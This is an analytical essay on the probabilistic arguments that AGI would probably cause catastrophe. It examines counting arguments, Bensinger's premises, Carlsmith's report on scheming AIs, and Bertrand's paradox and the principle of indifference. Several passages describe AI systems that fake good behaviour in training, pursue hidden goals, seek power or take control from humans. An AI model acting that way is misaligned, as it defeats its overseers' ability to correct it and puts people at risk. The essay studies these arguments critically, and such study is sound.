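# Is a good outcome from artificial general intelligence improbable? The probabilistic arguments and their unstated assumptions

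## What does it mean to call a good outcome from AGI improbable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build one, and for at least sixteen years some writers have argued that success would probably be a disaster for humanity, even if nobody meant any harm. The best-known recent version of this argument is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's central claim is that AI smarter than humans at everything would mean the end of life on Earth. Others who take the danger seriously put the chance of disaster at one in five or one in ten, and some think the arguments don't support any high estimate. A person's estimate of this probability is informally called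 their P(doom).

Some of this disagreement is about how AI works, and some comes from the wording. No one can check the claim that "a good outcome from AGI is improbable" until the speaker specifies what counts as AGI, how good the outcome must be, what they take as given, and how low a probability must be to count as improbable.

### What the words cover

The definition of AGI above is loose. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a more precise bar, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores a system on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old, but GPT-5's results show that a system can excel at mathematics and still fall well short of AGI on this definition. It got full marks for mathematics and zero for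 long-term memory storage.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ in ability, schooling and the tools they use. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way. These objections are serious for a mathematical theory of AGI, but they weaken an argument about risk less, because that argument needs a system that can plan and act well enough to matter, wherever the human level lies.

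Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds every human at nearly all cognitive work. Most of the pessimistic arguments are about superintelligence, and they apply to AGI only with the further premise that AGI would lead to superintelligence. Someone who thinks people could manage a human-level system but not a superintelligent one will therefore give very different answers depending on which system the question is about.

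An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control or prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three endpoints: the death of every human being, a collapse of civilisation that rules out recovery, and permanent disempowerment. Disempowered people may live on, even in comfort, but without any real influence over civilisation's direction or any realistic way of regaining it. Evidence for one endpoint need not be evidence for another. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, ranks AI as the largest such risk of the coming century. But he said in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that he was not claiming AI would kill everyone. He said it might keep humans around because they are interesting, in a future that it runs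 for its own ends.

An author who calls a good outcome improbable has to state the threshold for "good", which could be anywhere from bare survival to a flourishing future. Raising the threshold lowers the probability of a good outcome or leaves it unchanged.

### Probable given what?

Ord's estimate shows how much hangs on the condition. He gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. The 20% is a conditional probability, the probability of one event on the supposition that another happens. The usual notation is P(catastrophe | AGI), where the bar means "given". Multiplying gives the chance of both:

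P(AGI this century and catastrophe) = P(AGI this century) × P(catastrophe | AGI this century) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord's headline figure is the 10%, but the 20% is the one to compare with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because that title begins with "if".

The two quantities also change with different evidence. In an interview that Wiblin (2026) recorded in July 2026, Ord said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Suppose somebody gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years and keeps the 20%. Their probability of an AGI catastrophe within those ten years is then at most 6%. That sounds reassuring, but they consider AGI just as dangerous as Ord did in 2020. The conditional figure may also change with the arrival date, because AGI built after fifty more years of safety research may carry a different risk from AGI built next spring.

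A prior is the probability that someone assigns to a hypothesis before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Updating is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that the hypothesis is true with the chance that it is false, so 20% becomes 1 to 4. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a ratio, which is how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true divided by how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. For example, if an AGI passes a safety test that harmless systems pass 90% of the time and catastrophic ones 45% of the time, the ratio is one half. Someone who started with a 20% probability of catastrophe would halve the odds to 1 to 8, which is about 11%. Someone who started at 99% would update on the same result to about 98%.

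Ord said in his 2020 interview that evidence about AI risk is scarce, so people who start with different priors do not necessarily reach the same conclusion. Arguments meant to settle the prior therefore matter a great deal in this debate, and they include some of the main arguments for a bad outcome.

Taken literally, "improbable" means below 50%. Ord's estimates imply an 80% chance that humanity keeps control of its future even if AGI arrives, so someone can consider AI the gravest risk of the century without thinking a good outcome improbable, at least if keeping control is good enough. The pessimists mean something much stronger. Several of them describe a bad outcome as nearly certain, which puts the odds of a good one at perhaps 1 to 1,000, compared with 1 to 1 at the 50% threshold.

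### Two families of argument

Two theses appear in nearly every version of the pessimistic case, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave both their standard form. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The thesis concerns logical possibility, and Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means, such as staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact and acquiring resources, would serve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If this is right, people can predict something about a superintelligence's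 behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goals.

Present-day AI models get their behaviour in two stages. In pretraining, a program feeds a neural network a huge amount of text and adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next piece of text. In post-training, developers refine the result, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks or answers questions, a person or an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more common. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international expert report of that name, gains in ability come increasingly from post-training. Developers choose the text, the tasks and the scoring, and any goals the system has come out of that process rather than being written directly into the network.

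Arguments for a bad outcome fall into two families. The first is based on counting. People who make this argument claim that only a tiny part of all possible minds or goals would be good for humans, so the AGI we end up with will probably lie outside that part. Getting from "a tiny part" to "probably" requires a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each region of the space of possibilities gets, and they often don't state one.

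The other family of arguments lists conditions that must all hold for AGI to go well. Its developers must find a way to give it the goals they intend, their tests must catch the failures, their competitors must take the same care, and so on. If each of five conditions has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. The 80% has to be conditional because the conditions may not be independent. Ord, discussing disasters in general, pointed out that two events with a chance of one in a hundred each will coincide once in ten thousand, unless they are correlated. Conditions for success can be correlated too, and then a long list lowers the chance of a good outcome less than it seems to.

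A list of required steps can be written for catastrophe as well as for success. Sienicki and Sienicki describe catastrophe as a chain: an AI or its users do something hazardous, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, and then recovery fails too. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not establish the rest. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps would make catastrophe seem unlikely, just as multiplying the probabilities of the requirements for success makes survival seem unlikely. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction, and they warn that blocking one route to it leaves the others open.

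An objection to one family of arguments may not affect the other. Someone who proves that training does not pick goals evenly from the space of possible goals has answered the counting argument without addressing the list. Writers mix the two, and did so before anyone had trained a large language model.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In October 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel received hostile comments after describing his own AGI project on his blog. The commenters drew on the ideas of the Singularity Institute for AI, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and some told him that building AGI without a proof of its friendliness was as good as killing everybody. Goertzel knew the Institute well, having held the title of Director of Research there while it helped to fund his project. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel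 (2010) used the name "Scary Idea" for the position that work towards advanced AGI, without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", is highly likely to bring an involuntary end to the human race. This claim is conditional on the work going ahead without such a design, which is a narrower condition than AGI being built.

Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument for the idea anywhere. So he put one together from what people around the Institute had told him. It has four premises:

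1. A mind that somebody pulled at random from the space of all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may rapidly drift into something with little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it improves itself again and again and becomes vastly more intelligent, is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
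4. A hard takeoff from anything but a provably friendly design is highly likely to end in a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

He granted that the argument makes sense for anyone who accepts its premises. He called the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible", though it did not convince him, and he agreed much less with the other three. He wrote that human value has changed over the centuries, takes many forms and looks fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong sense of whether a takeoff from a friendly-seeming AGI would end well. His general complaint was that showing a disaster is possible is very different from showing it is likely.

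Goertzel attacked the random draw itself in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director. Goertzel recalled that Anna Salamon, a co-author of Muehlhauser's, had told a university class in 2010 that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, and had based this on the odds for a random mind. Goertzel replied that this was irrelevant, because "nobody is advocating building a random mind". He and others proposed to build one with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, and then to raise it with care. This is only Goertzel's account of the conversation, but Muehlhauser sympathised and conceded that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea, at least not to his satisfaction.

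One can accept that a random mind may well be unfriendly and still think this tells us very little about the minds that people will build. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, accepts that human-friendly minds are a small fraction of the physically possible ones, but disputes the inference from this to the AGIs that humans will in fact create. Ten years later, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel grants the claim about random minds with an "OK sure, probably", but says that real systems will come from a "very biased distribution" that starts from some version of human values.

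Most of the pessimist's answer is already in the 2010 reconstruction. Its four premises don't have programmers drawing a mind at random, but starting somewhere near human values. The takeoff then moves the system into the great majority of designs, which have no place for people. In his 2015 review, Goertzel accepts part of this. He tends to agree that an AGI free to modify itself would probably stop pursuing its original goals eventually. But he disputes what kind of mind it would become, arguing that neither a mind that humans engineered and taught nor its descendants would be random.

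The two sides roughly agree on the count, but disagree about the process that picks a mind and how much of the starting point survives once the system begins to change itself. Goertzel's own case is weak here. A biased distribution can favour bad goals as easily as good ones. He expects a good bias because he thinks developers will start from human values and raise the system well, but this assumes that the upbringing works. In 2010 he could only propose building early AGIs and studying their ethics by experiment. By 2025 he could cite training's meaningful influence on the behaviour of language models as a hint that machines can learn values.

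## How does the argument get from many possible goals to a probable catastrophe?

Since Goertzel put together the Scary Idea, several writers have set down the parts of the argument themselves, though they divide it up in different ways. In its strongest form nobody draws a mind at random. Its defenders grant that developers will train their systems, and that the systems will mostly behave well during training. Call a goal acceptable if a good outcome would follow from a superintelligence pursuing it. The premises are then:

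1. An AGI that developers build with anything like present methods will have goals, in the sense that it will steer the world towards particular outcomes.
2. Only a tiny share of possible goals are acceptable.
3. Training weeds out the goals that lead to bad behaviour during training, but a great many goals lead to good behaviour there, and acceptable goals are a tiny share of those as well.
4. Whatever else settles the AGI's goals does not favour acceptable ones by enough to make up for their scarcity.
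5. An AI with almost any unacceptable goal would have reason to take control from humans or to kill them.
6. It would be able to do so, and nobody would correct or stop it in time.

Therefore, if developers build AGI with anything like present methods, an existential catastrophe is very likely.

The argument has to use "good outcome" in the same sense throughout. If a good outcome requires only that humans survive and stay in control, more goals are acceptable and the second premise is harder to defend. If it requires a flourishing future, the second premise is easier to defend but the fifth is harder, because some of the goals it rules out would still leave humans alive and in control.

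### How small is the target?

The picture behind the second premise comes from Yudkowsky's June 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. He compared the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. He described a map on which all human minds fit into a tiny dot, inside a larger region of minds that humans might one day grow into, inside a vast sphere of all possible minds. Even if we consider only the minds that a trillion bits (yes-or-no choices) can specify, a claim that all minds do a certain thing has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false.

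Yudkowsky argued that people should not generalise over the whole space of possible minds. This rules out both "any superintelligence would be kind" and "any superintelligence would be hostile". His essay contributes the claim that the space is enormous and contains a mind with almost any consistent set of properties, but he did not assign probabilities to its different regions.

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He supports this by imagining minds that each lack one part of human values. A mind with everything except our dislike of repetition might find a single best experience and replay it forever. Another might produce the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend when neither had happened. A third, which he was not sure is possible, would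 make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them.

These cases matter for the count because they concern minds very close to ours. If losing any one of several parts of human values is enough to ruin the future, then most combinations of values close to ours also fail. Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one part is essential, not that every part is. He also made a claim about expected utility maximisers, which are agents that always take the action with the highest average score on some fixed scale. He wrote that the "vast majority" of possible maximisers would settle into repeating the best option they had found, but he gave no rule for measuring that majority. He said that the full defence would draw on about three-quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and that he would just deliver the conclusion.

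The 2025 book and its website keep the thesis but soften it in one respect. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the example of the missing taste for novelty but say they don't expect it to happen, because engineers who could get everything else right could almost surely fix that too. They also say nobody has to list and weigh every human value. In principle, people could build an AI with the goal of doing what humans mean, and the details would follow. They claim that this target is still small and that present methods are far from able to hit it.

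On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that an AI with millions of preferences would spare a little for us. They imagine that one of its preferences is for "free people getting what they want", and that it spends a billionth of the universe's resources on this. It might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The response is another counting argument, restricted to the small set of possible goals that mention human welfare at all.

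*Human Values Are Contingent* also makes a historical argument. It suggests that our ancestors may have predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, and that this may be why people wince at somebody else's injury. If human kindness arose in this particular way, there is less reason to expect it in a machine with a different history.

None of this explains why a miss would be deadly, since an AI with a pointless goal could in principle pursue it without harming anyone. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which he restated in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), supplies the missing step by describing what agents with different goals would have in common. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* with three goals: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping a reward button pressed. More factories would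 help with all three, because they could build computers, diamonds or walls around the button. An AI with any of these goals would probably want factories, and the land and energy to run them.

But Bostrom's thesis covers only "a wide range" of goals, and the fifth premise requires it to cover nearly all of the unacceptable ones. The premise also requires the convergent means to include removing humans from control. Later theorems about power-seeking were meant to supply part of that step.

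### Why good behaviour in training leaves the goal open

Goertzel objected that nobody proposes to build a random mind. The main reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that developers select an AI for its behaviour, and that the same behaviour can come from many goals.

In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than…*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might have acquired a preference for approving looks from the owner, or for bright colours, or most likely many preferences that together lead it to paint the barn red. The training program adjusts the network using only its score, and two AIs that paint the barn equally well get the same score whatever their preferences, so the score doesn't push the network from one set of preferences towards the other. The difference appears when the AI has options it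 didn't have in training. An AI that likes approving looks may then find a better way to get them than painting barns.

*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* applies this to today's chatbots. It says that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives that happen to line up with helpfulness would both act helpfully in typical cases. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes an example from the book in which training happens to produce mechanisms that steer the AI towards cheerful responses from users. In the example, once the AI is smarter, it invents interactions that it prefers to cheerful users.

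The book's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and it produced people who like sweet food and sex. For most of history those tastes served reproduction well enough. Then people invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, and contraception, which allows sex without pregnancy.

*IABIED Book Review* adds an AI experiment that the book does not use. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to play CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, and they always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked the coin up. In training, "go to the coin", "go to the end of the level" and "go to a yellow thing" had all earned the same reward. A single case shows that training can produce an unintended goal, but not how often it does.

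Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that a mature AI's preferences will be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", even though they call those preferences practically impossible to predict. *The Problem* (2025), published by their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains how both claims can hold by comparing the situation to a lottery. A person who knows nothing about the winning number should still expect to lose, and it would be a fallacy to put the chance at 50% because one either wins or loses. MIRI argues that most possible goals would be very bad for us, so most of the tickets are losing ones. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Lottery organisers make sure that every ticket has the same chance, but it is an assumption that every goal does.

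The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reduces the book's case to three premises: AIs built with current methods will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training; the world that such an AI would most want is basically worthless to humans; and a superintelligent AI would be able to get the world it most wants. He sees behind this case an older, more general argument that applies to any drives that are not exactly right. For the sake of argument, he accepts that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it can would create a worthless world. But he thinks developers should mostly avoid giving AIs long-term goals of their own, and should aim for systems that follow instructions and reject any option to seize power. He argues that such systems could be safe even if their motives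 were quite alien. If he is right, an argument based on counting acceptable goals applies to only some of the AIs that people might build.

### Bensinger's five premises

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether there was a canonical source for the argument for "AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI but was speaking only for himself, responded with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). He wrote that people who expect ruin do so because of many separate lines of evidence rather than a neat deduction, and that he structured the argument to help readers say which premise they doubt.

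His argument is about "STEM-level AGI", a system with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. Put a little more simply, it goes:

1. As a strong default, a STEM-level AGI will want to kill everyone if it gets the chance, provided that it understands its situation and does not care about human survival for its own sake.
2. As a strong default, such AGIs won't care about human survival for its own sake.
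3. As a strong default, developers will make early STEM-level AGIs capable enough to understand their situation and to kill all humans.
4. If it is very likely that no breakthrough comes first, then given these three defaults it is very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill all humans.
5. It is very likely that no breakthrough will come first.

He concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone. The first two defaults hold unless there are breakthroughs in alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals that people intend. The third holds unless there are breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination. "Early" usually means within five years of when a developer correctly recognises that it could build such a system within a year.

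The premise about killing humans is meant to show why an indifferent AGI would be dangerous. Bensinger says the argument needs more than ordinary instrumental convergence. It needs a catastrophic kind, in which most goals would give an AGI reason to kill everybody if it had an easy and reliable way to do so. He then adds a much stronger claim, that even the most careful developers will fail to remove this incentive from an AGI powerful enough to be useful. He needs this claim because careful developers might hope to use an AGI for a "pivotal act", a single intervention that stops everyone else from destroying the world.

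The counting argument supports only part of the premise about values. Bensinger cites the 2008 essay for a narrow claim, that AIs won't share our values if nobody tries to give them any. Developers do try, so he needs two more claims. The first is that nobody could load all of our core values into one of the first such AGIs. The second, which matters most for survival, is that even loading enough of them to prevent disaster is substantially difficult. He supports this second claim mostly with engineering arguments: people can't foresee every hazard, powerful optimisation magnifies small errors in a goal, and an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.

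According to the premise about capability, AI could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Bensinger argues that if some developers can build a dangerous system, many will soon be able to, and at least one will. He points out that other groups matched GPT-3 and ChatGPT in less than ten years.

The conditional premise connects the others, and Bensinger calls it fairly obvious. But he notes that a reader could accept three strong defaults and still deny that together they make anything very likely. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 73%. For that chance to exceed 90%, each would need about 97%. Bensinger's answer is to switch to a probabilistic argument, or to stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough for the conclusion to follow.

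Finally, the premises about what happens by default make an exception for breakthroughs, and a further premise holds that there will very likely be none. Bensinger admits that this premise is stronger than the argument requires, since a breakthrough might come and still not be enough. He "weakly" predicts that there will be none, which is modest support for calling it very likely.

In a companion post, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger counts plans, whereas the other writers count goals. He imagines a plan drawn at random from all the plans someone could write down, weighted by length, and known only to achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as inventing fast software copies of human brains. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that succeed at something so hard also involve gathering resources and eliminating threats.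 The weighting by length gives the argument a probability measure, which most counting arguments lack, though he only outlines it. To connect the argument to real systems, he separately claims that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. He thinks training on human writing doesn't change this, because a system can model humans without being human, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud.

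### Counting schemers

Carlsmith examined a more careful count in an earlier report, *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Carlsmith considers only the possible models that would score highly in training, and sorts them by why they would do so.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during a training episode. It could score highly because it values gold coins, something that nearly always goes together with them, or the reward itself. These are all fairly specific goals. A schemer could have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, since almost any such goal gives it a reason to score highly now as a means of achieving it later. This assumes that scoring highly now would help it achieve the goal. If it does, there are in some sense more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of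 the other kinds.

The strict counting argument goes directly from there to the conclusion that training will probably produce a schemer, unless there is a further argument against it. Carlsmith does not endorse this because he isn't sure how to make sense of the inference. The conclusion would follow if training were equally likely to pick each high-scoring model, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that may affect which training finds. Similarly, if Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't infer that he is ten times as likely to eat Chinese food tonight, because he may prefer Mexican food.

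Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score highly, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training will avoid them. The number of ways still matters here. Carlsmith doesn't give such weight to the idea that a model might game its training to get the laboratory's staff pay rises, because so few goals would lead to it. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and he worries that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because the people around him discuss it so much. Giving scheming substantial weight also falls well short of calling it very likely, so someone who wants the stronger conclusion needs the strict argument or some other support as well.

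Carlsmith cautions that simple counting ignores our power to select. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, yet people build cars without much trouble. Anyone who argues from the rarity of good goals must therefore also explain why selection will be too weak. The count of schemers is meant to provide that explanation because, according to that count, schemers would still be the majority after selection by score.

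### How much selection is enough?

If human values had twenty features that an AI could either have or lack, and losing any one ruined the future, only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible combinations would be acceptable. A uniform draw, which gives every combination the same chance, would pick it about once in a million times. Specifying that combination takes 20 bits of selection, one for each feature.

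Now suppose that training repeatedly discards half of the remaining parts and always keeps the acceptable one. Each halving is one bit of selection. After *k* bits there are 2^(20−k) parts left, so

P(acceptable) = 1 / 2^(20−k)

Ten bits raise the chance to 1 in 1,024, which still sounds hopeless. Nineteen bits raise it to one half, and twenty make success certain. In general, picking out a target that fills a fraction *f* of the space takes log₂(1/*f*) bits, so if the target were a thousand times smaller, training would need only about ten more bits.

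Carlsmith applies the same arithmetic to a more extreme case. He supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal, a ratio he made up, and that each training step provides at least one bit of selection. Training could then overcome the ratio in 100 steps, if avoiding a schemer improves the score enough to justify those steps. He understands from an informal conversation that training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

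A defender of the counting argument can reply that training may stop providing useful bits before it singles out the acceptable goal. Suppose that in the earlier space of 2^20 parts, 1,024 parts, including the acceptable one, lead to flawless behaviour in training. The scores provide ten bits by separating these 1,024 from the rest, but they can't separate the 1,024 from one another, even after a million more steps on the same tasks. The other ten bits have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from new tasks on which the goals lead to different behaviour, or from a way to read goals off the network's internals.

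They might also come from inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Say that this makes the acceptable part *w* times as likely as each of the other 1,023. Then

P(acceptable) = *w* / (*w* + 1,023)

The chance is 1 in 1,024 if *w* = 1 and one half if *w* = 1,023. A bias can also work against the acceptable part. If *w* is one tenth, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. The third premise of the counting argument is about how many parts remain after the scoring, and the fourth is that *w* is small compared with that number.

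### Which steps have an argument behind them?

The writers above argue for some part of every premise and take another part for granted.

| Premise | What its defenders argue | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will have goals | Long, difficult tasks require a system to keep steering towards an outcome, and companies want systems that can do such tasks | The goals concern the long-term state of the world |
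| Few goals are acceptable | Removing one part of human values can ruin a future, and those values have an accidental history | Some measure makes "few" definite |
| Many unacceptable goals survive training | Scores depend on behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour | Acceptable goals are a tiny share of the survivors |
| Nothing else favours acceptable goals enough | Developers have no reliable way to put a chosen goal into a network or to check that it is there | The surviving goals have roughly equal chances, or at least no strong bias helps the good ones |
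| Unacceptable goals lead to takeover | Resources and freedom from interference help with a wide range of goals | The "wide range" covers nearly all the goals an AI might have |
| The AI succeeds | Machines could think far faster than people, and the technology would spread quickly | Warning signs don't lead to an adequate response in time |

The assumption of roughly equal chances turns a count into a probability, and it depends on what one counts. Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals seems to be infinite, so saying there are "more" goals of one kind than another requires a measure. He adds that a literal count is possible on a real computer, because a network's internal numbers have only finitely many settings. But counting settings weights each goal by how many settings produce it, and the result may be very different from giving every goal the same weight.

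## Can a probability be read off a count of possibilities?

Suppose that one possible goal in a million is acceptable. If every goal is equally likely, an AGI has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with an acceptable one, but the count alone doesn't make the goals equally likely. People who assume that they are usually rely on the principle of indifference. Norton's *Problems for Probability* quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1921 version: if there is no known reason to expect one of several alternatives rather than another, they are equally probable.

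It seems like common sense that someone with no more reason to believe one claim than another should give the two equal probabilities. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, thinks this is close to true by definition. If a probability measures how much reason someone has to believe a claim, then giving A a higher probability than B implies having more reason to believe A.

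### What makes dice fair

A die lands on each face about one-sixth of the time because people design it to. Norton points out that dice are accurately made cubes and that players roll them vigorously, so no face has an advantage. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, add that if ordinary coins were unfair, people would use some other household object to make random decisions. They also note that a falling die turns on three axes and could in principle stop at any angle. Someone who assigned every orientation the same probability would expect to see dice balanced on a corner, which almost never happens.

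Norton has a similar example with two coins lying side by side. If somebody tossed both fairly, the chance that exactly one shows heads is one half. If a collector put them on display, exactly one is close to certain to show heads, because the collector probably wants visitors to see both sides. The possible arrangements are the same in both cases.

The principle of indifference can seem right even when we don't know how an outcome was produced. In one of Huemer's examples, a man has a playing card in his pocket and refuses to say how he chose it. Most people would put the chance that it is the four of clubs at 1/52. Someone could argue that the card is a three, a four or something else, so the chance of a four is 1/3, and that a four is either a club or not, so the chance of the four of clubs is 1/6. This is unconvincing because the 52 cards are obviously the natural way to divide the possibilities.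 The principle gives no clear answer when there is no natural division, or when there are several.

### A chord drawn at random

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic example in 1888. A chord is a straight line joining two points on a circle. Bertrand asked how likely a random chord is to be longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle.

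Let the circle have radius 1. Each side of the triangle then has length √3 and lies 1/2 from the centre. A chord at distance *d* from the centre has length 2√(1 − *d*²), which is more than √3 exactly when *d* is less than 1/2. The probability that a random chord is longer than a side is therefore the probability that it passes within half a radius of the centre.

One way to draw a random chord is to pick two random points on the circle and join them. We can turn the triangle so that one corner sits on one of the points. The three corners cut the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

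Another way is to pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is long enough if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

One can also pick a random point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is long enough if the point falls within a circle with the same center and half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

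| What gets equal chances | Chance that the chord passes within *x* of the centre | Chance that it is longer than the side |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the endpoints on the circle | (2/π) arcsin *x* | 1/3 |
| Distances from the centre | *x* | 1/2 |
| Positions of the midpoint inside the circle | *x*² | 1/4 |

Other answers are just as easy to get. If equal intervals of *d*ᵏ, the distance raised to some power *k*, are equally likely, the probability of a long chord is (1/2)ᵏ, which can be any number between 0 and 1. It is about one in a thousand when *k* = 10 and about 93% when *k* = 1/10.

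Bertrand wrote that none of his three answers was false and none was correct, because the question was badly posed. The physicist E. T. Jaynes disagreed in 1973. He argued that because Bertrand doesn't specify the circle's size or position, the answer must stay the same if the circle moves or changes size slightly. Only one distribution of chords meets this condition, and it gives 1/2, which is also the right answer for straws tossed onto a circle. Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, replies that Jaynes solved the problem about straws, which is only one version of Bertrand's. Jaynes's condition amounts to picking chords by drawing straight lines across the whole plane, and Bertrand's question doesn't require this method.

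Other writers hold that Bertrand treated several questions as one, each with its own answer. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that people wanted the principle to decide which quantity should get equal chances. If somebody has to specify the quantity first, they don't need the principle.

Switching to the maximum entropy principle, a rule for picking the most spread-out distribution that fits what one knows, doesn't help either. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, found that it handles the chords no better and leads to a new paradox. *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* is more lenient, interpreting Bertrand's result as the failure of labelling invariance, roughly the condition that equal chances stay equal when somebody describes the same events differently. Even on this reading, anyone who wants to use a uniform distribution must say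 what it is uniform over.

### Merging and splitting

The principle can also give conflicting answers in much simpler cases. Norton takes an example from Keynes about a book whose cover nobody has seen. The cover is either red or not red, and we have no reason to favour either, so the probability of red is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the probabilities of black and blue are also 1/2 each. The three add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1.

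The natural remedy, to divide the possibilities as finely as one can and give equal chances only to the smallest pieces, fails for colours because any band of the spectrum divides into narrower bands. Giving equal chances to bands of equal width yields different probabilities depending on whether width is measured in wavelength or frequency, since equal steps in one are unequal steps in the other. In Norton's figures, the band from 400 to 500 nanometres covers a third of the visible range of wavelengths but about 47% of the visible range of frequencies (150 of 320 terahertz).

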